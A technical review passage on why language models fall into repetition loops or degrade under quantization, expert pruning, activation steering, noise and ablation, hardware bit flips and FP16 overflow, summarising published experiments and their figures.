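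Zheng and colleagues counted wrong answers that repeated the same sentence, block or computation. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B gave no such answers at full precision, but two-bit versions trained with three earlier methods gave them on 11.4 to 54.0 percent of the questions. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B gave one such answer at full precision, and three-bit versions trained with the same three methods gave them on 6.7 to 11.1 percent.

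A control can also rule out quantization as the cause of looping. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026) studied Ornith-1.5-122B, an open mixture-of-experts reasoning model. Each layer has 256 feed-forward blocks, called experts, and selects eight of them for each token, plus one that all tokens share. Jha removed three quarters of the experts to make a two-bit version fit into less memory, then compared the result with the complete model on 120 easy and medium programming problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

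| Version | Problems solved | Outputs at the limit | Of these, in a verbatim loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit, a quarter of the experts | 71 | 44 | 44 |
| Two-bit, all experts | 107 | 11 | 0 |
| Four-bit, all experts | 110 | 8 | 0 |

The remaining experts had the same weights in both two-bit versions, so removing the other experts accounts for the difference between the versions. Without the complete two-bit model as a control, the 44 loops would have looked like another case of damage from quantization.

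The zero in the second row comes from only 120 problems, so a true loop rate of up to about 2.5 percent is still plausible. Harder problems or a longer limit might also have produced loops. The reference model had four-bit weights, not 16-bit ones. Jha's comparison also lacks a pruned model at higher precision, so it does not show whether removing experts would cause the loops by itself or only in combination with two-bit weights.

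## What happens when activations or embeddings are deliberately perturbed?

Researchers who perturb activations on purpose mostly use steering, noise injection or ablation. They can choose the place, direction, strength and duration of the change, whereas rounding changes nearly every weight in a model at once, in directions nobody chooses.

Steering adds the same vector at every step:

h′ = h + αv

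Activation steering adds αv to h, where h is the residual stream at one layer and token position, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. The steering vector is often the average activation over texts that show a trait, such as honesty, minus the average over texts that do not. Noise injection adds a random vector instead, usually a new one at each position. Ablation replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head, with zero, an average, or its value from another run.

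### The size of the push

The strength α means little by itself, because activations differ in length between models and layers. A more useful number is the size of the change relative to the activation:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖ = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Every later layer normalizes the residual stream before using it, rescaling the vector to a standard length. A large added vector therefore shrinks everything else in the stream. If the added vector v is perpendicular to the original vector h, the original content keeps a fraction 1/√(1 + ρ²) of its former size, where ρ is the length of v divided by the length of h.

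| ρ | Original content after rescaling | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 6° |
| 0.4 | 93% | 22° |
| 1 | 71% | 45° |
| 5 | 20% | 79° |

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered small models from one language to another by adding a vector to their activations. In layers 17 to 23 of Qwen 3.5-2B, the settings that switched the language and kept the text fluent had a ρ of about 0.1 to 0.4. The model collapsed completely only when the added vector was much longer than the original activation.

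Steering results can be hard to interpret when only the coefficient α is reported. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that steering vectors built from more example texts tolerated higher coefficients before the output became incoherent. They suggest that more examples make the vector less noisy. But the difference between the averaged activations also shrank as they added examples, so the same coefficient may have changed the model's activations less.

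### Repetition by layer and strength

Srivastav is one of the few researchers to study repetition itself. The experiments used Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers). For each layer, Srivastav looked for the direction that best separates English activations from Chinese or Spanish ones, and scaled it so that an α of 1 equals the average distance between the two languages. The study varied the layer, the prompt format and the strength, up to an α of 30, and produced over 1.26 million outputs. The repetition rate counts word or token sequences that recur within an output.

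In both models, the maps show the worst repetition when the push is in the final layer. Srivastav describes the final layers as traps that collapse into repetitive loops, but they do not fail at every strength. With an α of 0.5 in layer 24, Qwen's answers to English prompts were 98.1 percent Chinese characters, and the repetition rate was only 0.036. The rate was 0.043 in layer 17 with an α of 3.0, one of Srivastav's recommended settings. Good settings for steering from Chinese to English had rates of about 0.125. Srivastav lists no unsteered rates alongside these, so the gap between the two directions may partly reflect how often sequences recur in ordinary English and Chinese text.

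The final layer may be fragile because no later layer can dampen the perturbation. The perturbation may also be larger there, since the same α can correspond to a different ρ in each layer. A vector added to the last layer's output never reaches the KV cache, so a loop would have to depend on the vector being added repeatedly and on the text already written.

The paper's sample outputs stop after a few dozen words, often mid-sentence. The repetition rates therefore show that strongly steered models start repeating, but not whether they would have stopped on their own.

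Steering also damaged outputs without causing repetition. Some outputs mixed languages, such as a reply to a Spanish prompt that began "La statement you provided". In another case, the unsteered Qwen correctly answered in Chinese that Bob Dylan had received the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. When steered towards English in layer 18, it answered in fluent English that he had never received it.

### Repetition across a conversation

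In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measured repetition in much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B. They gave the models system prompts asking for dishonest or dismissive answers, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. A second, unsteered copy of the model played the user. The conversations lasted five turns for honesty and ten for compassion.

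They compared three ways of applying the vector. Uniform steering adds the same amount to every token's activation. The other two first measure how far the activation already lies along the steering direction and change it only if it is not past a threshold. One moves it to a target value, and the other reflects it across the threshold.

Suppose honest activations average +2 along this direction, dishonest ones average −2, and the threshold is 0. Uniform steering with a strength of 1 adds the difference of 4 to every token. A token at −1 moves to 3, and a token already at 3 moves to 7, far above the honest average. If its target is the honest average, the targeting method moves the first token to 2, while a full reflection moves it to 1. Both methods leave the second token at 3.

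Herbster and colleagues counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and four-word or four-token sequences repeated from an earlier turn. The sentence count can also detect paraphrases. Both counts tend to rise as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers also measured unsteered conversations. Uniform steering led to high repetition within and across turns, and the selective methods led to substantially less.

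The researchers had chosen each method's settings by scoring single answers for coherence, requiring a score at least 90 percent as high as that of a well-behaved, unsteered model. Uniform steering met this standard but still became repetitive in conversation. A fluent answer can score well on its own even if the model nearly repeats it in the next turn. Repetition across turns is milder than a repetition loop because the model still finishes each reply.

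### Low coherence without a count of loops

Most steering studies use another language model to grade the text. Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from writing in capitals to impersonating Marie Curie, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. As the steering coefficient rose, the target trait became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance kept falling towards zero.

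Bas and Novak write that steering produced repetitive or irrelevant output more often than prompting did, but they give no counts. Their coherence score covers logical consistency as well as fluency, so a contradictory answer, a string of unrelated words and a loop can all score low. A coherence score of 49.3 therefore does not show how common loops were.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that common benchmarks can miss a collapse that a judge detects. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas. Coherence fell earlier and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed within 0.5 percent for all but one persona, even at steering strengths that made the written answers incoherent. Multiple-choice answers are short, which leaves little room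 for a loop.

They also used the unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered text, but in Qwen this perplexity did not track coherence. Perplexity can improve when a model loops, because repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose an answer has 100 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 2, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. If the model then adds 300 looped tokens with a loss of 0.01 each, the average loss falls to about 0.51 and the perplexity to 1.7.

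### Leaving the region seen in training

Steering may cause this damage by moving activations to places where later layers have not learned to use them. Activations from ordinary text seem to occupy only a small part of the available space, and researchers often picture this part as a thin, curved surface called a manifold. A small push keeps an activation near the manifold, but a large push in a straight line moves it away, and later layers then decode it unreliably.

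Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that a validity factor D decreases with distance from the manifold:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)⁻ᵖ

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation lies on the manifold, L sets how far it can move before validity drops, and p sets how quickly the drop continues. With α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, D is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.1 at 6. General competence, which they call utility, depends on D alone. Preference for the target trait depends on the push multiplied by D:

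utility = βᵤ D(α) + bᵤ

preference = (cα + βₚ) D(α) + bₚ

The constant c measures how well the steering vector lines up with the trait, and the other constants describe the unsteered model and any offset. For small α, D stays close to 1 and preference rises linearly with α. For large α, the decay outweighs this rise, which could explain why Bas and Novak found that traits weaken again under strong steering.

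To test the formulas, Xu and colleagues prepared pairs of answers to the same question, one with the trait and one without. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability. The researchers fitted curves to results from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets. Most curves explained over 95 percent of the variation, and the worst explained 83 percent.

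The good fits are stronger evidence for the shape of the curves than for the proposed explanation of that shape. The formula has separate values of α₀, L and p for positive and negative steering, which gives a utility curve up to eight adjustable numbers, so it could fit many smooth curves with a single peak. The tests used probabilities of prepared answers, so they did not measure distance from the manifold or how often the model looped when it wrote its own text.

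### The same bias at every step

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers an explanation that does not require a manifold. The steering vector favours the same tokens at every step, and as α grows, this constant bias outweighs the information from the text.

Their argument follows the vector through the network. The residual stream carries αv to the end, and later layers add their own results, R. These layers read a normalized stream, so R stays bounded however large α becomes. The final activation is h + αv + R. Dividing it by a positive α does not affect the result of the final normalization, so the model might as well use

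v + (h + R) / α

The second term disappears as α grows. In the limit, the logits are the product of the output matrix and the normalized steering vector, so the prompt has no influence.

What happens before that limit is easiest to see in a simplified model without normalization. If sₖ is the amount by which the vector raises the logit of token k per unit of strength, the probability of the token is proportional to pₖ exp(αsₖ), where pₖ is its original probability. As α increases, the logarithm of the steered probability changes at the rate

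sₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ(α) sⱼ

As α rises, a token becomes more probable as long as its sₖ is above the current average. That average also rises, so most tokens that start above it gain probability at first and then lose it to the few with the highest sₖ. In the invented example below, s is 2 for "joy", 1 for "smile" and 0 for "the".

| α | "joy" | "smile" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 2 | 29% | 20% | 51% |
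| 4 | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| 6 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters. At a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens for the concept "depression" included "sadness" and "despair". In some cases a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the output degenerated.

They did not measure repetition, but in their limit the logits no longer depend on the text. Greedy decoding must then choose the same token forever, which is a single-token loop. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would instead draw from the same few words in random order. A phrase loop could arise there only by chance, because each word in a phrase depends on the words before it. At moderate strengths the context still matters, so a bias towards a few words could produce the first repetition, and self-reinforcement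 could then sustain a longer loop.

The two explanations do not exclude each other, and researchers have tested only some of their predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | Utility is highest near zero strength and falls on both sides | Close curve fits in two models |
| Off-manifold | Damage grows with distance from the manifold | Distance not measured in the fits |
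| Constant bias | Most favoured tokens rise and then fall, and a few dominate | Found across the tested models |
| Constant bias | Average loss on ordinary text is U-shaped near zero and then levels off | Found across the tested models |
| Constant bias | The target concept appears more often as strength increases | Mostly found, less reliably when steering early layers |
| Both | Strong steering produces repetition loops | Not tested in either paper |

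The fragile final layers in Srivastav's maps fit the constant-bias explanation more easily. After a perturbation at the end of the last layer, only a normalization and the output matrix remain, so there is little later computation for an unusual activation to disrupt. The comparison by Herbster and colleagues fits both explanations, because selective steering reduces the constant bias and also keeps activations closer to their usual range. A more direct test would add the steering vector's effect to the logits without changing the activations. If the model looped just as often, the bias would be enough to explain the loops.

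### Removing components instead of adding a vector

Ablation often does less damage than strong steering, but the effect depends on the component removed. Izawa and colleagues identified three attention heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B that contribute strongly to personas. When they told the model to adopt a persona and set the output of these heads and some others to zero, the persona faded, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable. Removing random heads did not weaken the persona in the same way. In the LessWrong project, by contrast, removing six induction heads from GPT-2 small increased local repetition.

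Steering only those three heads also worked better than steering the whole residual stream. For the humorous persona in Qwen, steering the three heads gave an average trait score of 60.7 at a coherence of at least 80, while steering the residual stream after the feed-forward part gave 17.8. Izawa and colleagues suspect that a vector added to the residual stream also amplifies unrelated information. They compared the methods at similar coherence rather than at equal ρ, so a smaller disturbance could explain some of the benefit.

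Srivastav removed a single direction instead of whole heads. If d is the language direction, with length 1, and μ is the average activation, the ablated activation is

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

This sets the language coordinate to its average and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. In the final layer of Qwen, it reduced the share of Chinese characters in answers to Chinese prompts from 89.0 to 17.6 percent, and the model mostly wrote English instead. In early and middle layers it made no difference. Srivastav gives no repetition rates for this intervention.

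### Random vectors of equal length

To test whether the language vector's direction mattered and not just its length, Srivastav replaced it with random vectors of the same length. In layer 18 of Qwen, with an α of 5.0, the language vector raised the share of Chinese characters in answers to English prompts from zero to 99.4 percent, while random vectors raised it to 2.7 percent. For Chinese prompts, the language vector lowered the share from 89.0 to 0.1 percent, while random vectors lowered it to 86.6 percent. Random vectors had more effect on Llama, partly changing its output language in the later layers.

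The difference arises because activations in these models have 2,048 dimensions, and a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by about 1/√2048, or 2 percent. A random push of the same length therefore moves the activation very little along the language direction.

Adding a random vector should still move the activation away from the manifold. If the manifold locally extends in 100 of the 2,048 dimensions, about 95 percent of a random vector's squared length lies outside those dimensions. A simple version of the off-manifold explanation therefore predicts that random vectors damage the text at least as much as the language vector does. Srivastav's comparison cannot test this prediction, because Srivastav reports only the output language for random vectors, and nonsense in Latin letters would also count as non-Chinese. Hiraoka and Inui found that activating random neurons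 made many texts repetitive, but they did not match the size of the disturbance.

### Fresh noise

Both of these random controls seem to have used the same perturbation throughout an output. Noise that changes at each step should behave differently, most clearly when it is added directly to the logits. If every logit receives independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution with a long upper tail, and the software picks the token with the highest total, each token has the same probability of being chosen as under sampling at a temperature of 1. Fresh noise in the logits can therefore turn greedy decoding into ordinary sampling, which made loops rarer in the tests by Pipis and colleagues.

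It is harder to predict what noise in earlier layers will do, because later layers transform it and the cache preserves some of its effects. Kolawole and colleagues found that their puzzle solvers could partly repair fresh errors but not constant ones. If this extends to ordinary language models, adding a constant vector should sustain loops more readily than adding fresh noise of the same size.

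None of the six steering papers includes this comparison. A researcher could make it by applying a directed vector, a fixed random vector, fresh noise and an ablation to the same layer at the same ρ, and counting loops the same way in all the outputs.

### Stable regions

A stable region, or plateau, is a part of activation space where small changes barely affect the output. Greedy decoding creates a simple plateau, because a change that leaves the top token in place has no visible effect. Suppose noise shifts the difference between the two highest logits by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the top token has a probability of 52 percent and the only alternative has 48, the noise reverses their order in about 47 percent of steps. If the probabilities are 99 and 1 percent, the order reverses about twice in a million steps.

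An established loop can therefore be very stable, since the probabilities of its tokens are close to 1. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 2, another token overtakes one with 99 percent probability about once in 100 steps. This would interrupt the loop within 100 tokens about two times in three, although the model might still fall back into it. Noise this strong would also change many of the close choices in ordinary text, which can cause plenty of other errors.

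The steering studies provide indirect evidence that performance changes little near the unperturbed activation. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, the added loss is proportional to α² when the steering strength α is small, so halving α cuts the added loss to a quarter. Xu and colleagues found that utility stays near its maximum for a narrow range of strengths. But these results don't establish a distinct stable region, because almost any smooth curve is flat at its minimum or maximum. Such a region would also need a boundary where the output changes abruptly, and averaging over many prompts can hide such boundaries.

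### Noise in the input embeddings

Noise added to a token's embedding can affect every layer. If a researcher adds noise once to the stored embedding table, each token has the same wrong embedding wherever it appears, as it would after a bit flip in the table. If the researcher instead adds different noise at each position, two copies of the same token enter the network with different embeddings.

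Whether the noise is fixed or fresh could affect loops, because an induction head has to match the current token with an earlier copy. Fixed noise leaves the copies identical, so the match can survive even if the model misidentifies the word. Fresh noise makes the copies less alike and should weaken the match, which might make loops rarer while causing more errors of other kinds. These predictions are based on how induction heads work, not on measurements.

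The closest evidence on noise in the embeddings comes from steering in early layers, and the results vary. In Qwen, Srivastav's steering from English to Chinese had little effect in early layers, but steering from English to Spanish had an effect in layers 5 to 7. In Llama, steering toward Chinese had an effect from layer 4. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that under strong steering in early layers, the tokens that came to dominate were less often related to the intended concept. Later layers evidently transform an early perturbation, so noise in the embeddings may favour different words than equal noise near the output.

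## What happens when a few values are badly wrong?

Unlike rounding or steering, a flipped bit changes only one number, but it can make that number tens of thousands of times too large. Software faults can do similar damage when a number overflows or when the model receives the wrong positions for its tokens. Most studies of such faults measure wrong answers and crashes instead of loops.

### Why the position of the bit matters

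FP16, a common 16-bit floating-point format, uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. If s is the sign bit, e the exponent field (0 to 31) and f the fraction field (0 to 1,023), the value for e between 1 and 30 is

x = (−1)ˢ · 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ · (1 + f/1024)

If e is 0, the value is zero or a very small number. If e is 31, the value is infinity when f is 0 and NaN when it isn't. NaN is short for "not a number" and is the result of undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity.

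The number 1.0 has e = 15 and f = 0. Flipping its lowest fraction bit raises f to 1 and the value to about 1.001. Flipping the top exponent bit has a much larger effect, because that bit counts for 16. In 0.5, it changes e from 14 to 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. In 1.0, it changes e from 15 to 31, and the value becomes infinity.

| Original number | Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
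| 1.0 | Lowest fraction bit | 1.001 |
| 1.0 | Highest fraction bit | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | Sign bit | −1.0 |
| 0.02 | Top exponent bit | about 1,311 |
| 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 1.0 | Top exponent bit | infinity |
| 1.5 | Top exponent bit | NaN |
| 4.0 | Top exponent bit | 0.00006 |

Most weights are much smaller than 1, and flipping the top exponent bit of such a weight multiplies it by 65,536. No other single flip can raise a number below 1 to 2 or more, so roughly one random flip in sixteen is dangerous.

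Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested this by flipping chosen bits in activations. Without any fault, Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, answered 84.0 percent of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. It scored 62.8 percent when the flip hit the top exponent bit and between 80.5 and 92.9 percent when it hit other positions. The figures for single positions must be noisy, since the highest is above the fault-free score, but the gap between the top exponent bit and the rest is large.

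The harm from a flipped bit depends on the number format. BF16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, and flipping the top one multiplies a small number by 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The 32-bit format FP32 also has eight exponent bits, but a random flip is half as likely to hit the top one because there are twice as many bits. In an eight-bit integer, a flip moves the stored value by at most 128 of its 256 levels. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best with quantized integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and then BF16. Coarse integers can therefore make single flips less harmful, even though their rounding can cause loops. However, the integers' scale factors are usually floating-point numbers, and a flip in one of them would affect a whole group of weights.

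### From one number to a whole vector

A single huge number can distort everything around it because of normalization. Many models use the form

yᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / √((1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ²)

where x is the residual stream at one token, n is its length and gᵢ is a learned constant. Suppose that x has 4,096 elements of about 1, and a fault turns one of them into 32,768. The square root is then about 512 instead of 1. Before multiplication by the constants, the faulty element becomes 64 and all the others shrink to about 0.002, so the next layer receives almost nothing of the original content.

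A fault in a stored weight can put a huge number into the same element at every step. The effect would then resemble very strong steering, in which the prompt loses its influence on the output.

In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that normalization largely determines which faults matter. They flipped high-order bits in the results of matrix multiplications in OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B. The models were most sensitive to errors in the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix. Both add their results to the residual stream, which is then normalized. Errors in queries and keys did less harm. They can misdirect attention, but no token's attention weight can exceed 1.

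Xie and colleagues also kept the total error constant and split it into different numbers of equal errors. The two sensitive matrices tolerated this total only when it was split into many small errors. The less sensitive ones tolerated many small errors or a few large ones, and a moderate number of medium-sized errors did the most harm. The same total error can therefore have very different effects depending on whether it consists of many small errors, as in rounding, or is concentrated in large ones, as in a bit flip.

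Huang and colleagues also found that the last feed-forward matrix was the most sensitive to errors. Flips in that matrix's output in the final layer lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0 to 76.8 percent for Phi, from 82.1 to 72.1 percent for DeepSeek's 7B chat model and from 85.0 to 74.6 percent for Google's Gemma 7B. They attribute this to the matrix compressing a long vector into a shorter one, which concentrates the error. But in the models that Xie and colleagues tested, the attention output matrix was also sensitive even though it does not shorten its input, which fits the normalization account better.

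### Single flips cost little on average

Huang and colleagues tested these three models on thirteen benchmarks, flipping one random bit per run. They compared transient faults, which flip a bit in an activation just after the model computes it, with persistent faults, which flip a bit in a weight. The table gives the three models' average accuracy when the flip occurred while they were processing the prompt.

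| Benchmark | No fault | Flip in an activation | Flip in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 61.2% | 60.4% | 59.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 22.3% | 21.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 36.4% | 35.2% | 34.5% |

On these tasks, which require longer answers, a flipped weight reduced accuracy about twice as much as a flipped activation. The largest average loss for any task and timing was about 5 points. On multiple-choice questions, the largest average loss was about 4 points, and the two kinds of fault did similar damage during prompt processing. Flips in later steps barely changed multiple-choice scores because the first generated token already decides the answer.

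A second flip in the same weight did slightly more damage than the first. Phi's average over the thirteen benchmarks was 65.5 percent without faults, 64.0 percent with one flip and 61.9 percent with two.

These averages combine many harmless flips with a few severe ones, so they don't show what a severe flip does to the text. Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which makes loops more likely, but they scored only whether the answer was right. They also capped HumanEval outputs at 512 tokens, which leaves little room for a long loop. The only change in behaviour they describe is that the DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese.

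### Which layers and which steps are fragile

To compare layers, Huang and colleagues flipped the same bit in the same kind of activation in each layer while the model produced its first token. On the ARC science questions, which Phi answers correctly 85.2 percent of the time without faults, accuracy was between 81.3 and 82.2 percent for flips in the first 29 layers and about 80.3 percent for flips in the last three. Their explanation is that later computations can dampen a wrong value from an early or middle layer before it reaches the logits, while an error in the last layers has little or no computation after it. This correction was only partial, since flips in the first 29 layers still lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and flips in the last three lowered it by only 1 or 2 points more.

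Xie and colleagues found the opposite order, with earlier layers somewhat more vulnerable. They injected errors during prompt processing, when an error in an early layer can corrupt the keys and values that all later layers store for the prompt. Huang and colleagues introduced their flips after the model had processed the prompt, and the flips affected only the pass for its last token. This difference in timing could explain the disagreement, but neither group tested that.

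Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, found no common pattern across models in which layers were most fragile. The first layer was by far the most fragile in Llama 3.2 3B, while the fragile layers in GPT-2 Large were scattered through the network. In the two Qwen3 models, a single layer in the second half stood out. Generalizing from one model about where a fault does most harm is therefore risky.

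Timing also matters. In Phi, flips in the first few generation steps were harder to recover from than flips after 32 or 64 steps. Huang and colleagues then injected 100 faults at every fourth step of the answer to one math word problem. At most steps, nearly all the answers stayed correct, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10 points. They suspect that such steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as a number that the model later uses in a calculation. Another possibility is that the top two candidate tokens were nearly equally likely at those steps, as at the uncertain positions where Lotfi and colleagues found that rounding changes the output most.

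Flips in the KV cache did less damage than flips in the weights. They lowered accuracy on ARC by from 0.2 points in the DeepSeek model to 0.8 points in Phi, with almost no difference between keys and values. The choice of layer made more difference. In Phi, accuracy was 82.5 percent with flips in the cache of layer 8 and 73.3 percent with flips in layer 9. Huang and colleagues report similar trends for tasks with longer answers, but their detailed results are for ARC, where the answer is a single letter, so those results don't show how a corrupted cache entry affects a long text.

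### Many flips at once

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the number of flipped bits widely in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*. They applied bit error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ to the weights, where the rate is the probability that any given stored bit flips. They tested three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 1.5B, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B) on problems from the 2024 AIME, and a group of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They repeated each setting ten times.

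The next table converts each rate into the expected number of bit flips in a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights and gives the hardware for which Wen and colleagues consider that rate typical.

| Bit error rate | Typical hardware | Expected flips | Of these, in the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | Data-centre memory with error correction | 0.13 | 0.008 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | On-chip memory at normal voltage | 13 | 0.8 |
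| 10⁻⁸ | On-chip memory at reduced voltage | 1,280 | 80 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Hardware exposed to radiation | 128,000 | 8,000 |

Wen and colleagues sorted the faulty outputs into four categories. Token corruption covers nonsensical sequences, including repeated or malformed tokens. Language drift means mixing languages, such as English and Chinese. Logical corruption covers readable text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops. Premature termination means the output stops before the reasoning is complete. Token corruption and logical corruption both include repetition alongside other failures, so the results do not show how often loops occurred.

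At the lowest rates, most faulty answers to the mathematics problems showed logical corruption. Language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption dominated at high ones. In the programming task, the change was abrupt. Logical corruption dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, and above that rate every faulty output showed token corruption.

This shift may be caused by a few enormous weights rather than an accumulation of small errors. When Wen and colleagues damaged only the attention or feed-forward weights, the change from logical to token corruption came at bit error rates between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸. At roughly those rates, an 8-billion-parameter model starts to contain flipped top exponent bits, which can make a weight enormous.

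The results at the lowest rates need more caution. At 10⁻¹², about 88 percent of runs with an 8-billion-parameter model would contain no flip, so most of its wrong answers would be ordinary mistakes. Pipis and colleagues also found that the three reasoning models often loop on AIME problems when undamaged. Attributing the logical corruption to bit flips would require the same breakdown for the undamaged models, which the discussion of the four categories does not include.

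Embedding tables were comparatively robust. Models with damaged tables kept some of their accuracy at higher error rates, and at a rate of 10⁻⁷ they showed mainly logical corruption or language drift instead of malformed tokens. Size may explain part of this, since a smaller component receives fewer flips at the same rate, and the feed-forward weights make up over 60 percent of a typical model. But size cannot be the whole reason, because the output matrix in the Llama model is as large as the embedding table and was more sensitive. The model uses only one row of the embedding table for each token it reads, so a flip in the row of a rare word usually has no effect, whereas it uses every row of the output matrix at every step.

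Mixture-of-experts models benefit in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts version of Phi was more robust to flipped weights than the ordinary version, because only 20 to 30 percent of its experts were active on the test questions.

### Faults inside GPU instructions

The experiments described so far changed weights or activations directly. A real fault can also corrupt a processor register that holds a memory address or a loop counter. Chai and colleagues therefore flipped bits in the registers of individual instructions on an Nvidia A100 while it was running six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They ran each model 4,000 times.

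On average, 21.7 percent of runs were abnormal with one fault and 85.6 percent with eight. Independent faults would produce almost exactly this increase: if each has a 0.783 probability of leaving a run undisturbed, the probability that all eight do is 0.783⁸, or 14 percent, so 86 percent of runs would be abnormal. The increase therefore gives no sign that the faults make each other worse.

"Abnormal" covers crashes and any output that differs from the fault-free one by even a single token, so abnormal text is not necessarily bad. Most of the increase came from crashes, which cannot produce loops and were often caused by corrupted addresses. Experiments that damage only weights and activations leave out address corruption, so they will overstate how often hardware faults affect the text.

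Among 200 runs that finished with a changed output, Chai and colleagues traced 89 percent to wrong numbers and 11 percent to wrong addresses. In one case, a bit flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, as happens when the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number flips. Flips in that bit changed the output without a crash in up to about 24 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with around 1 percent or less for the lower bits they tested.

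Chai and colleagues also measured how often an error in each component's result made the final output wrong. Errors in the output matrix's result did so most often in all six models. Wen and colleagues had found the output matrix less sensitive than the attention and feed-forward weights, but they used the same error rate for every component, so larger components had more flips.

### Output stuck on one token

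A bit flip in the output matrix is the clearest example of how a hardware fault could cause a single-token loop. Each row of this matrix produces the logit of one token. Suppose a flip changes one weight in the row for "the" from 0.02 to 1,311, and the matching element of the final activation is 0.5. The flip adds about 655 to the logit of "the", while competing logits usually lie within a few dozen units of one another. At any ordinary temperature, the model would keep choosing "the" as long as that element stayed positive, and would never choose it while the element was negative. This example is calculated, and none of the soft-error studies counts such cases.

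Numbers can also overflow without any hardware fault. The largest finite FP16 number is 65,504. An attention score starts as a sum of products. If a head has 128 dimensions and each product is 600, the sum is 76,800, which FP16 stores as infinity. Dividing each product by √128 before adding would give 6,788, which fits, so the order of operations can decide whether a model works. In December 2025, the developers of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on local hardware, merged a change by JohannesGaessler (2025, *CUDA*) that corrects an FP16 overflow in one of its attention routines. The title confirms the overflow but doesn't describe the text that users saw.

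One infinite attention score is enough to ruin the rest of an output. Software usually subtracts the highest score from every score before converting them to shares, and infinity minus infinity is NaN. Any sum that contains NaN is also NaN, so all of that head's attention shares become NaN, and then so do the residual stream and the logits. The later layers also store NaN in their keys and values for that token, and every later token becomes NaN when it attends to those entries.

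What the user sees depends on how the software picks a token from such logits. Three outcomes have some documentation.

With sampling, the program may stop with an error. In *when i use torch.float16,i face this problem*, als-991011, a user of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, reported an error about infinite, NaN or negative values in the probabilities. Switching to another attention implementation fixed it. Another user in the same discussion got outputs such as "!" and "![]![]" and fixed them with the same change. The shared fix suggests a numerical fault in attention, but the posts include no logits, and no maintainer confirms the cause.

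A server can also check for NaN and end the reply. In *return null*, sakuramiko35 posted a log for the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B. The reply stopped after one token with the reason "NaN happened", and the user received an empty answer instead of a loop.

The third outcome is that the model outputs the same token at every step. Greedy decoding uses argmax, which returns the position of the highest number in a list. A list containing NaN has no highest number, so argmax needs a special rule. For example, r-xla's *nv_argmax*, part of an array library for the programming language R, returns the position of the first NaN by default. If all the logits are NaN at every step, this rule always selects the first token in the vocabulary. The library is not a program for serving language models, and programs that are may use a different rule.

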